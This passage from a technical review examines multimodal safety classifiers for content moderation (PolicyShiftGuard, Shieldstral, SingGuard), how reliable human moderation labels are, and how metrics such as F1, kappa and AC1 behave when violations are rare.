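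These results also complicate the case against supervised fine-tuning, since the caption stage is supervised and still transferred well. The text a model learns to write probably matters as much as the training algorithm. The average score on general vision tests fell slightly with both stages, from 56.9 to 53.1, whereas reinforcement learning alone left it unchanged. The second stage also lowered F1 in two categories, from 72.9% to 62.0% on illegal activity and from 76.5% to 74.9% on political content.

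### PolicyShiftGuard: one image, two policies

LlavaGuard's labels come from people applying a default policy. Song and colleagues generate theirs from recorded facts and logical rules, which makes it easy to label one image under many policies. Three VLMs record the facts about each image by majority vote, and they were unanimous on 97.5% of about 476,000 individual judgments.

Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category. If any of them blocks the image, the correct answer is "true" plus the category. In the first stage of training, Song and colleagues shuffle the order of the policies and change their identifiers, so that the model can't rely on, say, the nudity policy always coming first. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9%.

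The second stage uses matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair have the same image, but one policy blocks it and the other permits it. A margin loss penalises the model unless its "unsafe" score is sufficiently higher under the blocking policy:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(true | q⁺) − s(true | q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the permitting policy, s is the model's score for "true" (unsafe), and m is the required margin.

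The museum handgun example illustrates this loss, using invented scores and a margin of 1. A model that reacts mainly to the gun might give "true" a score of 2.1 under the school policy and 1.8 under the military-history policy, a difference of 0.3, so the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If training moves the scores to 2.4 and 0.9, the difference is 1.5 and the loss is zero. Raising the "true" score for guns by the same amount under both policies doesn't reduce the loss, because the difference stays the same.

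The margin loss doesn't guarantee two correct verdicts. Scores of 2.4 and 0.9 could both be high enough for the model to answer "true". Song and colleagues therefore combine it with terms that train the exact answer, separate safe from unsafe on each prompt, and keep the category correct:

L = L_CE + λ_l L_label + λ_p L_pair + λ_w L_cat

The λ values set the weight of each term. The margin loss makes the model compare examples on the two sides of the boundary. When the researchers removed it but kept the additional training examples near the boundary, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, which is lower than before the second stage.

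The test has two parts, one using policies from the family seen in training and the other using policies held out of training. The scores are F1 percentages.

| | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 |
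| People | 89.1 | 91.1 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best average of any model that Song and colleagues tested, but while it beats Gemini 3 Flash by about 20 points on familiar policies, it loses by seven on held-out ones. The smaller version did almost as well on the familiar policies, but its score was nearly 38 points lower on the held-out ones. On held-out policies, fine-tuning raised the larger model's F1 from 12.1% to 67.0%. It lowered the smaller model's F1 from 56.1% to 47.8%, although that model's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.1%. A platform whose rules differ a lot from the training policies might do better with a strong general model.

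### Shieldstral: many questions about the same content

Mistral released Shieldstral's weights on August 4, 2026. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the guard as small enough to run on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Shieldstral's training set has 54.1 million samples, all yes/no questions, and is about 10,000 times the size of LlavaGuard's.

*Shieldstral* explains how one piece of content can produce several samples. A photograph of a street fight, for instance, could appear with the question "Does this image show violence?" and the answer "yes", then with "Does this image contain nudity?" and the answer "no". A model that answers "yes" to anything harmful will get the second question wrong. For text, Mistral also had a language model rewrite harmless passages so that they violated one category but not a closely related one.

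Only 4.5 million of the samples involve images. Language models can't produce new unsafe photographs, so Mistral varied the questions instead, using about 2,000 phrasings based on 14 visual subcategories. Around 30% are reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so that "yes" doesn't always mean a violation. Many of the harmless examples are ordinary photographs from general image datasets.

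To test whether the method carries over to new categories, the developers wrote a separate set with different names and boundaries. Before safety training, the base model never flagged anything on the validation version. Training on public data gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding the rewritten passages raised it to 84.4%. The final model blends the weights of three models: 60% from the one trained on all the data, 30% from the one trained on public data alone, and 10% from a general instruction-following model. Blending raised F1 to 88.7%, as precision rose from 75.9% to 92.0% and recall fell from 95.0% to 85.7%.

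That is good evidence of adaptability for text, but the test doesn't include images. On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral's average F1 was 83.8%, ahead of OmniGuard's 77.6%, though LlavaGuard-7B had the top score on its own test images, at 81.4%. From the image questions, the model also mostly learns which type of harm a moderator is asking about. High scores on broad categories don't show that a model can recognise exemptions within a rule, such as one for medical teaching in a rule on nudity.

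### SingGuard: editing the rules and recomputing the label

*SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closest to imitating how platforms revise their policies. The developers edit an existing rule by widening its scope, adding an exemption, requiring evidence of intent or changing its priority. Models then relabel the content under the edited rule. Labels can change from unsafe to safe, as in LlavaGuard's data, and also from safe to unsafe. Other examples include only some of the rules, or present the rules in different words and formats.

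The training set has about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images. More than a million samples include step-by-step reasoning that checks each rule. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. The correct safe/unsafe verdict counts for 80% of the reward and the correct rule for 20%.

SingGuard's first word is a provisional verdict, which it gives before reasoning. The developers were concerned that, after supervised training, the reasoning might simply justify that verdict. During reinforcement learning, they therefore exclude the first word from the update and reward the final answer. This makes it easier for the model to reach a final answer that differs from its provisional verdict.

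Reasoning slows classification and adds little accuracy on ordinary images. When the developers compared the 8-billion-parameter model's modes on six image benchmarks, the slow mode had an average F1 of 91.2% and took 7.28 seconds per item, while the fast mode had an average of 90.6% and took 0.43 seconds. Song and colleagues found that versions of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason first were both slower and less accurate, with an average F1 of 64.6% for the larger model instead of 76.9%. *SingGuard*, however, reports a benefit from reasoning when the rules change. The results may differ because of model size, training data or the way each team taught its model to reason.

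The best SingGuard model scored 80.0% on UnsafeBench, compared with 72.2% for SafeGuard-VL and 64.1% for PolicyShiftGuard. But its training data included UnsafeBench's training images, so it had learned from the same annotators' decisions. Scores for the same guard also vary widely between papers.

| F1 on UnsafeBench (%) | Reported by Song and colleagues | Reported in *SingGuard* |
|---|---|---|
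| GuardReasoner-VL | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.1 | 48.5 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 47.3 | 53.2 |

Differences in the prompt, the policy text or the handling of unreadable replies could produce gaps like these. The 45-point gap for GuardReasoner-VL is larger than almost any improvement these papers report for a training method. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than between papers.

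### What a platform gains and what it may lose

The clearest gain is speed. PolicyShiftGuard usually answers in five tokens or fewer, and the 7-billion-parameter version takes 164 milliseconds per image, compared with 273 for the same model before fine-tuning. In Song and colleagues' measurements, GPT-5.4 took about one second and Gemini 3 Flash about six. Slower models may be unusable for a platform that checks every upload before it appears.

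A fixed format also makes replies easier for software to read. Xu and colleagues made each of SafeVision's category names and structural markers a single token, which made inference 18% faster and accuracy 1.3% higher. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from passing nearly everything, as it did for LlavaGuard and Shieldstral, but higher recall can come with more over-flagging.

The fixed format can be a limitation when a platform wants a different kind of answer. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between allowing a request to an AI assistant, allowing it with a warning, asking for more information, and refusing. An untuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had an average F1 of 43.8% across the four choices, compared with 34.5% for Llama Guard 4 and 22.0% for Shieldstral. The order was reversed on ordinary safe/unsafe benchmarks, where Shieldstral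 averaged 76.1% and the untuned model 41.4%.

Mistral built Shieldstral to answer yes or no, so the four-way test measures it on a task it wasn't designed for. The requests also came from conversations with an assistant rather than from posts on a platform. Still, many platforms need more than two outcomes. They may put a warning over an image, restrict it to adults or send it to a human reviewer. With a yes/no guard, a platform has to write and test a separate question for each outcome, whereas a general model can at least attempt the whole decision from a new set of instructions.

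## The human decisions used as the reference

The scores in the previous sections were calculated with the reference labels as the right answers. The people who assigned those labels were doing different jobs. Some were enforcing a platform's rules, some were researchers who had studied a policy, and some were crowd workers giving their own view of a picture. A model that agrees with 90% of the labels has therefore matched a different kind of judgment in each case.

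| Who decided | What they decided | What a model's agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, in past enforcement | Whether to act on the post | The model reproduces the platform's record, mistakes included |
| Professional reviewers | Whether the post breaks the policy, as their employer trained them to read it | The model applies the policy much as the reviewers do |
| Researchers | Whether the post breaks the policy, as they understand it | The model reads the policy as a few careful outsiders do |
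| Crowd raters | Often, whether the content is harmful or hateful | The model shares that group's view |
| People shown the model's verdict | Whether the verdict is acceptable | People don't object to the verdict |

Some test sets have no human verdicts at all. Song and colleagues, for example, compute theirs from recorded facts and logical rules.

### A platform's past enforcement

Platforms make millions of moderation decisions that apply their real policies to real posts, but many of these decisions are automated. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), Instagram removed 14.3 million pieces of unpaid content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and automated systems made 12.3 million of those removals. A VLM that matched this record would mostly be matching decisions made by older software.

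Moderation records are even less reliable for content that stayed up, because often nobody reviewed it. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts themselves, they found violations in 83.7% of the posts the platform had flagged, but also in 34.6% of unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones.

In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimates that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If a researcher used Instagram's removals as the violating half of a test set, up to about one in eight of those labels could be wrong.

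The reference labels can also change over time. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. A model whose verdicts stayed the same could have scored differently against the new labels. Meta has also announced that it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If those measurements become reference labels, a model's agreement with them will partly be agreement with other AI tools.

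### Reversals on appeal

An appeal produces a second decision on the same content, so reversals give a rough idea of how reliable first decisions are. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge platforms' moderation decisions, and large platforms publish the outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. By Maynard's count in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions in the second half of 2025. The share was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Platforms define complaints differently, so YouTube's low share doesn't show that its moderators are more accurate.

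Meta's figures for Instagram in the first half of 2025 show how much the rate varies by policy. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Policy | Complaints about removals | Items restored | Restored, as a share of complaints | Restored, as a share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% | 13% |
| Bullying and harassment | 140,573 | 28,834 | 21% | 3% |
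| Violence and incitement | 107,074 | 19,960 | 19% | 3% |
| Hateful conduct | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% | 2% |
| All policies | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% | 4% |

The share of wrong removals is probably between the figures in the last two columns. The 37% is pushed up because people tend to appeal when they think they have a case, and the 4% is kept down because many others never complain. Both shares are also approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals, and Meta warns that some restored items were not errors and some errors are never reversed.

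Software made about 90% of the removals under both policies, so automation doesn't explain why nudity decisions were overturned so much more often than hateful-conduct decisions. One possible reason is that a second reviewer can quickly see that a nipple is covered, whereas an insult is just as hard to judge the second time. Users who complained that Instagram had left something up succeeded much less often, with Meta removing the content in about 8% of those cases.

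Users can then go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's experts decide whether the platform followed its own policy, including the exceptions. They disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which they could review the content. The rate was 52% for removed content and 63% for content left up. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The experts recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so.

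Users cared enough to pursue these disputes, so the 59% reversal rate is weak evidence about ordinary posts. It does show that trained people applying the same policy can reach opposite conclusions on contested posts. In more than 7,000 other cases, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default, without reviewing the content, because the platform didn't supply it. Counting these default decisions would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. They may also explain much of the 85.5% rate that Maynard reports for all out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025.

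### Moderators who overrule each other

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied how often moderators reverse one another without an appeal. They analysed five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

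Bots were involved in many of these disputes, but the paper's two breakdowns are hard to reconcile. In one, 54% of the disputed cases involved only people. In the other, 87% began with a bot and ended with a person, and only 8% began and ended with a person. Disagreement between people could therefore account for anywhere from about 1% to 7% of the log. Even the higher figure may understate how often moderators would disagree, because the log shows a dispute only when a second moderator returns to an item and changes the decision. The communities, many of them political or controversial, had volunteered to publish their logs.

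The disputes were often about intent. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which moderators had given a reason, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, produced few disputes. Some reversals only corrected a crude filter's mistakes. For example, one bot removed a comment in which a user jokingly called themselves a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms.

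Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as the correct label. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who reversed the decision had served 51 days longer on average than the one who made it. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The difference could also arise because junior moderators are reluctant to overrule senior ones, in which case the last decision would reflect rank as well as judgment.

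They also gave six language models each community's description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals) of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on cases where people disagreed. The test set was half approvals and half removals, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The models received each comment without the surrounding conversation, and stronger models might do better. But the labels also contribute to the low score on disputed cases, because many of them would have been the opposite if a different moderator had acted last.

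### Raters with different backgrounds

Moderators in one community at least share its rules. Crowd raters may share very little, and researchers have tested how much their backgrounds matter.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image. Raters scored, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found the image and how harmful others would find it. The reliability of their ratings was low, at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers had favoured images that split an earlier panel of policy-trained raters, so a random sample would probably have produced more agreement.

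Raters' backgrounds explained only part of their disagreement. The probability that a randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure was 0.57. Small differences can still change the verdict of a small panel. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably pass.

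The study also compared the varied raters with the policy-trained panel and two guard models. The panel's majority marked 24% of the images as unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%, but only 9% were marked unsafe by all three. Two classifiers can flag almost the same share of images but mostly different ones. All three missed many images in the bias category that the varied raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues call these possible blind spots, but acknowledge that they didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of lived experience.

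Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, compared hate speech labels across countries. They took 300 English memes, had the captions translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and recruited 445 people in or from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Each annotator received a definition of hate speech, and at least five people from each country judged every meme. The majority judgment became that country's label for the meme.

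On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78%, and the United States and India least often, at 67%. All five agreed on 44%. Only the German majority labelled as hate speech a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", which alludes to the mass sexual assaults in that city on New Year's Eve 2015.

When the researchers drew two groups of five annotations at random from all countries, the groups' majorities agreed on 79% of the memes. Average agreement between countries was only five points lower, so most of the disagreement would have occurred even without sorting people by country. The memes dealt with religion, ethnicity and other sensitive subjects, so random groups would probably disagree less often about ordinary posts.

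Bui and colleagues then asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the differences between those two countries. About 85% of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one country, and 5% concerned translation errors. The choice of annotators also affects which model looks accurate. Across 50 combinations of model, language and input, the VLMs agreed most with the American labels in 42. A company that tested one of these models only against American labels would overestimate how well it matches the views of people in India.

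### Agreement with a verdict already on the screen

All of these people judged the content for themselves. Helff et al. instead showed three coworkers, who weren't safety specialists, 105 images each with LlavaGuard's rating, category and written rationale. Reviewers who chose "correct" went straight to the next image, while those who chose "incorrect" got three more menus where they could mark which parts were wrong. They agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales.

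Independent labels would probably have matched LlavaGuard less often. For a borderline image, a reviewer might find either rating acceptable and so accept the one displayed, especially if it comes with a plausible explanation. Disagreeing also took more work. Suppose the reviewers, working alone, would have chosen LlavaGuard's rating for 80% of the images, and that they accepted the displayed rating for 40% of the rest. Measured agreement would be 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 88%, the same as in the study.

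The images came from collections such as ImageNet, where LlavaGuard rated 98.5% of images safe. If the sample was similarly harmless, a program that always answered "safe" would also have had high agreement. The study is more useful for assessing the rationales, because people have to see an explanation to judge it. In at least 7% of the assessments, the reviewer accepted the rating but rejected the rationale.

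To measure agreement on verdicts, researchers should have people label the images before seeing the model's verdict. They can also measure how much seeing that verdict influences reviewers by showing some of them a deliberately wrong one and counting how many accept it.

### How label errors change a score

The larger LlavaGuard had a balanced accuracy of 94% on clear-cut images in its own test set. Helff and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels keep the score from reaching 100%. They may be right, but mistakes by the model would also lower the score. People who haven't seen the verdicts would have to label the images again to distinguish between these explanations.

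Suppose that 10% of a test's labels are wrong at random, and that a model is right about 95% of the items. With two possible verdicts, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If a model correctly classifies 95% of items as violating or not violating a policy, and the annotators are right on 90%, the model's measured accuracy is 86%, assuming that the model and the annotators make mistakes independently. A perfect model would score only 90%. If all the model's mistakes fall on items that the annotators also got wrong, it scores 95%, and if none do, it scores 85%. A model trained on the same annotators' decisions can score higher than its true accuracy because it learns to repeat their mistakes.

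Label errors do more damage when violations are rare. Take 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) violate the policy. If annotators wrongly label 1% of the 9,800 allowed posts as violating, they add 98 false violations to the 200 real ones. A perfect model flags only the real ones, so its measured recall is

200 / (200 + 98) = 67%

Its measured accuracy is still 99%, which hides the problem. In a test set with 5,000 violating and 5,000 allowed posts, the same 1% error rate would add only 50 false violations, and measured recall would be 99%. Labels that are good enough for a balanced benchmark may therefore be too poor for a realistic stream of posts.

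In this example, a second reviewer could find all 98 errors by checking only the 298 posts labelled as violating. Finding violations that annotators had missed would also require checking a sample of the other posts. Researchers sometimes save time by rechecking only the posts on which the model and the label differ. This favours the model, because rechecking those posts can turn its apparent mistakes into correct answers but can't reveal mistakes that the model and the annotator share.

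### Majority vote, expert adjudication and keeping the split

A majority vote works well against careless slips. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of the time. That suits a plain rule, such as one against visible genitals. It doesn't help if all three misunderstand the same exception. On questions of offence, the result also depends on who is in the pool, as the Cologne meme shows.

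Expert adjudication is better for difficult wording, provided the expert knows what the policy's writers meant. Majumdar and colleagues had two researchers label each post separately and a third settle their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.813. But none of the three worked for Bluesky, so their labels may not match what Bluesky would have decided. A platform's policy team can give a more authoritative answer, and it should write down the reason so that the next reviewer can apply it.

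The third option is to keep every rater's answer. If 12 of 20 raters find an image hateful, the dataset records 60% rather than "hateful". Rastogi and colleagues favour this approach because a single "ground truth" can hide valid interpretations. It suits questions about how an audience will react, such as whether a picture needs a warning screen. A platform still has to choose one action for each post, but it can send evenly split cases to a human reviewer. Researchers can also score a model separately on unanimous and divided items, so that a few hundred closely split items don't obscure its mistakes on easy ones.

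### What the rule says and what it should be

A 12–8 split doesn't show whether the raters disagree about what the rule means or about what it should be. On the history forum from the earlier example, members may post photos of real firearms only in museum displays. Suppose someone posts a photo of an antique pistol in a glass case at a gun shop. Two moderators might disagree about whether the case counts as a museum display, and the forum's owners can settle that by clarifying the exception. Another moderator might accept that the current rule allows photos of museum displays but think the forum shouldn't show guns at all, and clarifying the wording won't resolve that disagreement.

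Crowd studies often mix mistakes in applying a policy with disagreements about what it should prohibit. The raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study judged how harmful an image was, not whether it broke a written policy. If they found an image harmful and the policy-trained panel passed it, the panel may have made a mistake, or the policy may allow an image that the raters would rather prohibit. The annotators in *Multi3Hate* had a short definition to apply, which leaves a lot to each person's own norms. Some may also never have heard of the assaults in Cologne, and so couldn't have seen what the meme referred to.

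A better design is to ask annotators whether the policy as written prohibits the content and which clause applies, and then to ask separately whether the policy should prohibit it. Researchers should score a policy-conditioned classifier against the answers about the written policy. If most annotators say that the policy allows an image but should prohibit it, "allowed" is the correct verdict, and the policy's writers have a reason to reconsider the policy.

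## Measures of agreement and what they hide

Even with sound reference labels, a classifier can look excellent or poor depending on the measure and the share of test posts that violate the policy. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of allowed posts, and researchers run it on two sets of 100,000 posts. Half the posts in the first set violate the policy, while 2.7% do in the second, as in the random Bluesky sample.

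| | 50% prevalence | 2.7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 45,000 | 2,430 |
| Violations missed | 5,000 | 270 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 2,500 | 4,865 |
| Allowed posts passed | 47,500 | 92,435 |

These counts produce the scores below. The last column is for a program that passes every post in the second set.

| | 50% prevalence | 2.7% prevalence | Passes everything, 2.7% prevalence |
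|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.500 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.33 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The classifier has the same error rates in both sets, so every difference between the first two columns comes from the mix of posts. Precision falls because the second set has 36 allowed posts for every violation. The classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of those allowed posts, or 4,865, which is twice the number of violations it finds. F1 falls because precision does. Accuracy rises slightly, but the program that does nothing has the highest accuracy.

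### Scoring against the human label as the truth

Balanced accuracy takes the human label as correct and measures how often the classifier is right when violating and allowed posts count equally:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Specificity is the share of allowed posts that the classifier passes, here 95%. Recall depends only on the violating posts and specificity only on the allowed ones, so balanced accuracy stays at 0.925 at any prevalence. This makes it useful for comparing tests with different proportions of violating posts. But it doesn't show that, at 2.7% prevalence, two out of three removals would be wrong.

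The area under the precision-recall curve also takes the human label as correct. It measures how well the classifier's scores rank violations above allowed posts, across all thresholds. A common way to calculate it is average precision:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall if the platform flags the k highest-scoring posts. Suppose a test set has two violations, which the classifier ranks first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first violation and 2/4 at the second, and each violation raises recall by 0.5, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

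A random ranking has an expected area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the prevalence, so the same area can be good on one set and bad on another. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech in Nigerian Twitter posts, reports an average precision of 34% in real traffic, where 0.16% of posts were hateful. That is about 200 times what a random ranking would score, but on a balanced set it would be worse than random, which would score about 50%.

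A better-known plot, the ROC curve, shows recall against the share of allowed posts that the classifier flags. The example classifier is at the same point in both sets, with 90% recall and 5% of allowed posts flagged. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when one class is rare, because people misinterpret specificity. In the second set, the classifier produces 4,865 false alarms, even though a specificity of 95% suggests there will be few.

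### Treating the human as a second opinion

Kappa, alpha and AC1 don't assume that either party is right. Swapping the model and the human leaves each score unchanged. All three start from the observed agreement, pₐ, and subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

They differ in how they estimate chance. If h is the share of posts that the human marks as violating, m is the model's share, and q is the average of the two, then:

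- Cohen's kappa: pₑ = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)
- Krippendorff's alpha: pₑ = q² + (1 − q)²
- Gwet's AC1: pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would if each kept its own flagging rate but chose posts at random. Alpha uses one flagging rate for all raters, which suits interchangeable annotators, and it can handle more than two raters and missing labels. For two raters, it also adjusts the observed agreement pₐ to (1 − 1/(2n))pₐ + 1/(2n), where n is the number of posts, but the adjustment is negligible in a large test. AC1 also corrects for chance, but its chance term never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one verdict becomes more common than the other.

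In the balanced set, all three chance terms are close to 0.5, so the coefficients match. In the second set, the human marks 2.7% of posts as violating and the classifier marks 7.3%. Kappa's chance term is 0.904 because two raters who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. The observed agreement of 0.949 covers 47% of the distance from 0.904 to 1. AC1's chance term is 0.095, so nearly all the agreement counts as beyond chance. With two possible verdicts, the chance terms of alpha and AC1 always add up to 1, so the two coefficients move in opposite directions.

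Statisticians disagree about whether kappa or AC1 is misleading when one category is rare. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, the observed agreement was 0.84, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They call the low kappa a paradox and recommend always using AC1. But one evaluator never chose "community" and the others chose it four and six times, so the low kappa correctly reflects how little evidence there was that the panel could identify community-randomised trials.

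AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a book chapter by Gwet, objects more generally that kappa's chance term is a real probability of agreement only if the two ratings are independent, which they are not when competent people rate the same item. That is a good reason not to read a kappa of 0.47 as "47% of the agreement is genuine", but it doesn't make AC1 a better choice for moderation, where the purpose is to find the rare class. In the table, AC1 is higher for the program that never flags anything than for the classifier that finds 90% of violations.

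Researchers often describe these coefficients in words, using Landis and Koch's scale, where 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. The example classifier's kappa rating falls from "almost perfect" to "moderate" even though the classifier itself does not change.

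Pooling different kinds of posts can inflate kappa too. The agreement score of 0.813 between Majumdar and colleagues' two annotators is a kappa, and it matches the result of pooling all 4,000 posts. The annotators first disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, 120 of the posts that resembled moderated ones, 163 of the moderated posts and none of the posts from verified organisations. If each annotator flagged about as many posts as are flagged in the final labels, kappa was about 0.4 on random posts, 0.7 on posts resembling moderated ones and 0.4 on moderated posts. The pooled figure is higher than any of these because it also reflects the annotators' ability to tell pornography from a university's announcements.

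### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

If a classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, its precision at a new prevalence follows from a short formula:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Helff and colleagues balanced LlavaGuard's test images across categories and ratings. The larger model's recall and balanced accuracy were both about 91%, so it wrongly flagged about 9% of the safe images. If 2.7% of images were unsafe, the same error rates would lower its precision from 88% to about 21%.

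Even that projection may be wrong, because the false-positive rate depends on which allowed posts are in the test. By Majumdar and colleagues' scores, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of allowed random posts, about 12% of allowed posts that resembled moderated ones, and none of the posts from verified organisations. A test set with many posts that resemble moderated ones would therefore overstate the model's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, while one with many posts from verified organisations would understate it.

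The violations can differ as well. If researchers collect them by searching for slurs or known pornography, the test will have few of the ambiguous cases found in a real stream. *HateDay* (2024), which examines hate speech in a representative day of Twitter posts, found that scores on standard test sets and functional tests greatly overstate how well detectors work on random posts. It attributes part of the problem to offensive posts that aren't hate speech, which are much more common in real traffic than hate speech is. Political hatred was also more common than its place in research datasets would suggest. Both Twitter studies cover only text, but nothing in these explanations is specific to text.

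### Few violations, wide intervals

A random sample avoids those problems but contains few violations. At 2.7% prevalence, 1,000 posts include 27. If a classifier finds 18 of them, recall is 0.67, and each further post would change it by almost four percentage points. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the figure is. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

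where p is the measured recall, n is the number of violations and z is 1.96. For 18 out of 27, it runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. The classifier may be missing half the violations or fewer than a fifth. The 973 allowed posts don't help, because recall depends only on the violations. To narrow the interval to about five points either side, researchers would need some 340 violations, which means labelling about 12,600 random posts.

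The same shortage affects comparisons between models. Suppose a second classifier finds the same 18 violations plus three more, raising recall to 0.78. Only those three posts distinguish the two classifiers. If the classifiers were equally good, all three posts would still favor the same one a quarter of the time.

Researchers can find more violations for the same effort by sampling risky posts more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that does this every day, favouring posts that are widely seen or likely to violate the policy. The system measures prevalence as a share of views instead of posts, so violations that more people see count for more.

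Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which an existing filter rates 10,000 as risky. Researchers label 1,000 of the risky posts and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each labelled risky post stands for 10 posts, and each of the others for 990. If 400 of the risky posts and two of the others violate the policy, the estimated total is 4,000 + 1,980 = 5,980, or 0.6% of all posts. The method saves a lot of labelling, but a third of the estimate comes from two posts.

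In Manickavasagam's system, a multimodal language model with the policy in its prompt labels the sample, and researchers check it against a set of trusted labels. That introduces another source of error. The example classifier would flag 7.3% of the second set, although only 2.7% of the posts are violations. Researchers can correct for this if they know its error rates:

prevalence = (flagging rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

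With the true rates, this gives (0.073 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2.7%. If the researchers assumed a false-positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, they would estimate a prevalence of only 1.5%. An interval based only on the number of sampled posts would be too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the labels.

### Thresholds, calibration and the cost of errors

Most measures in the table describe a classifier at one threshold. A classifier's operating point is its chosen threshold, together with the recall and false-positive rate that threshold produces. The best operating point depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

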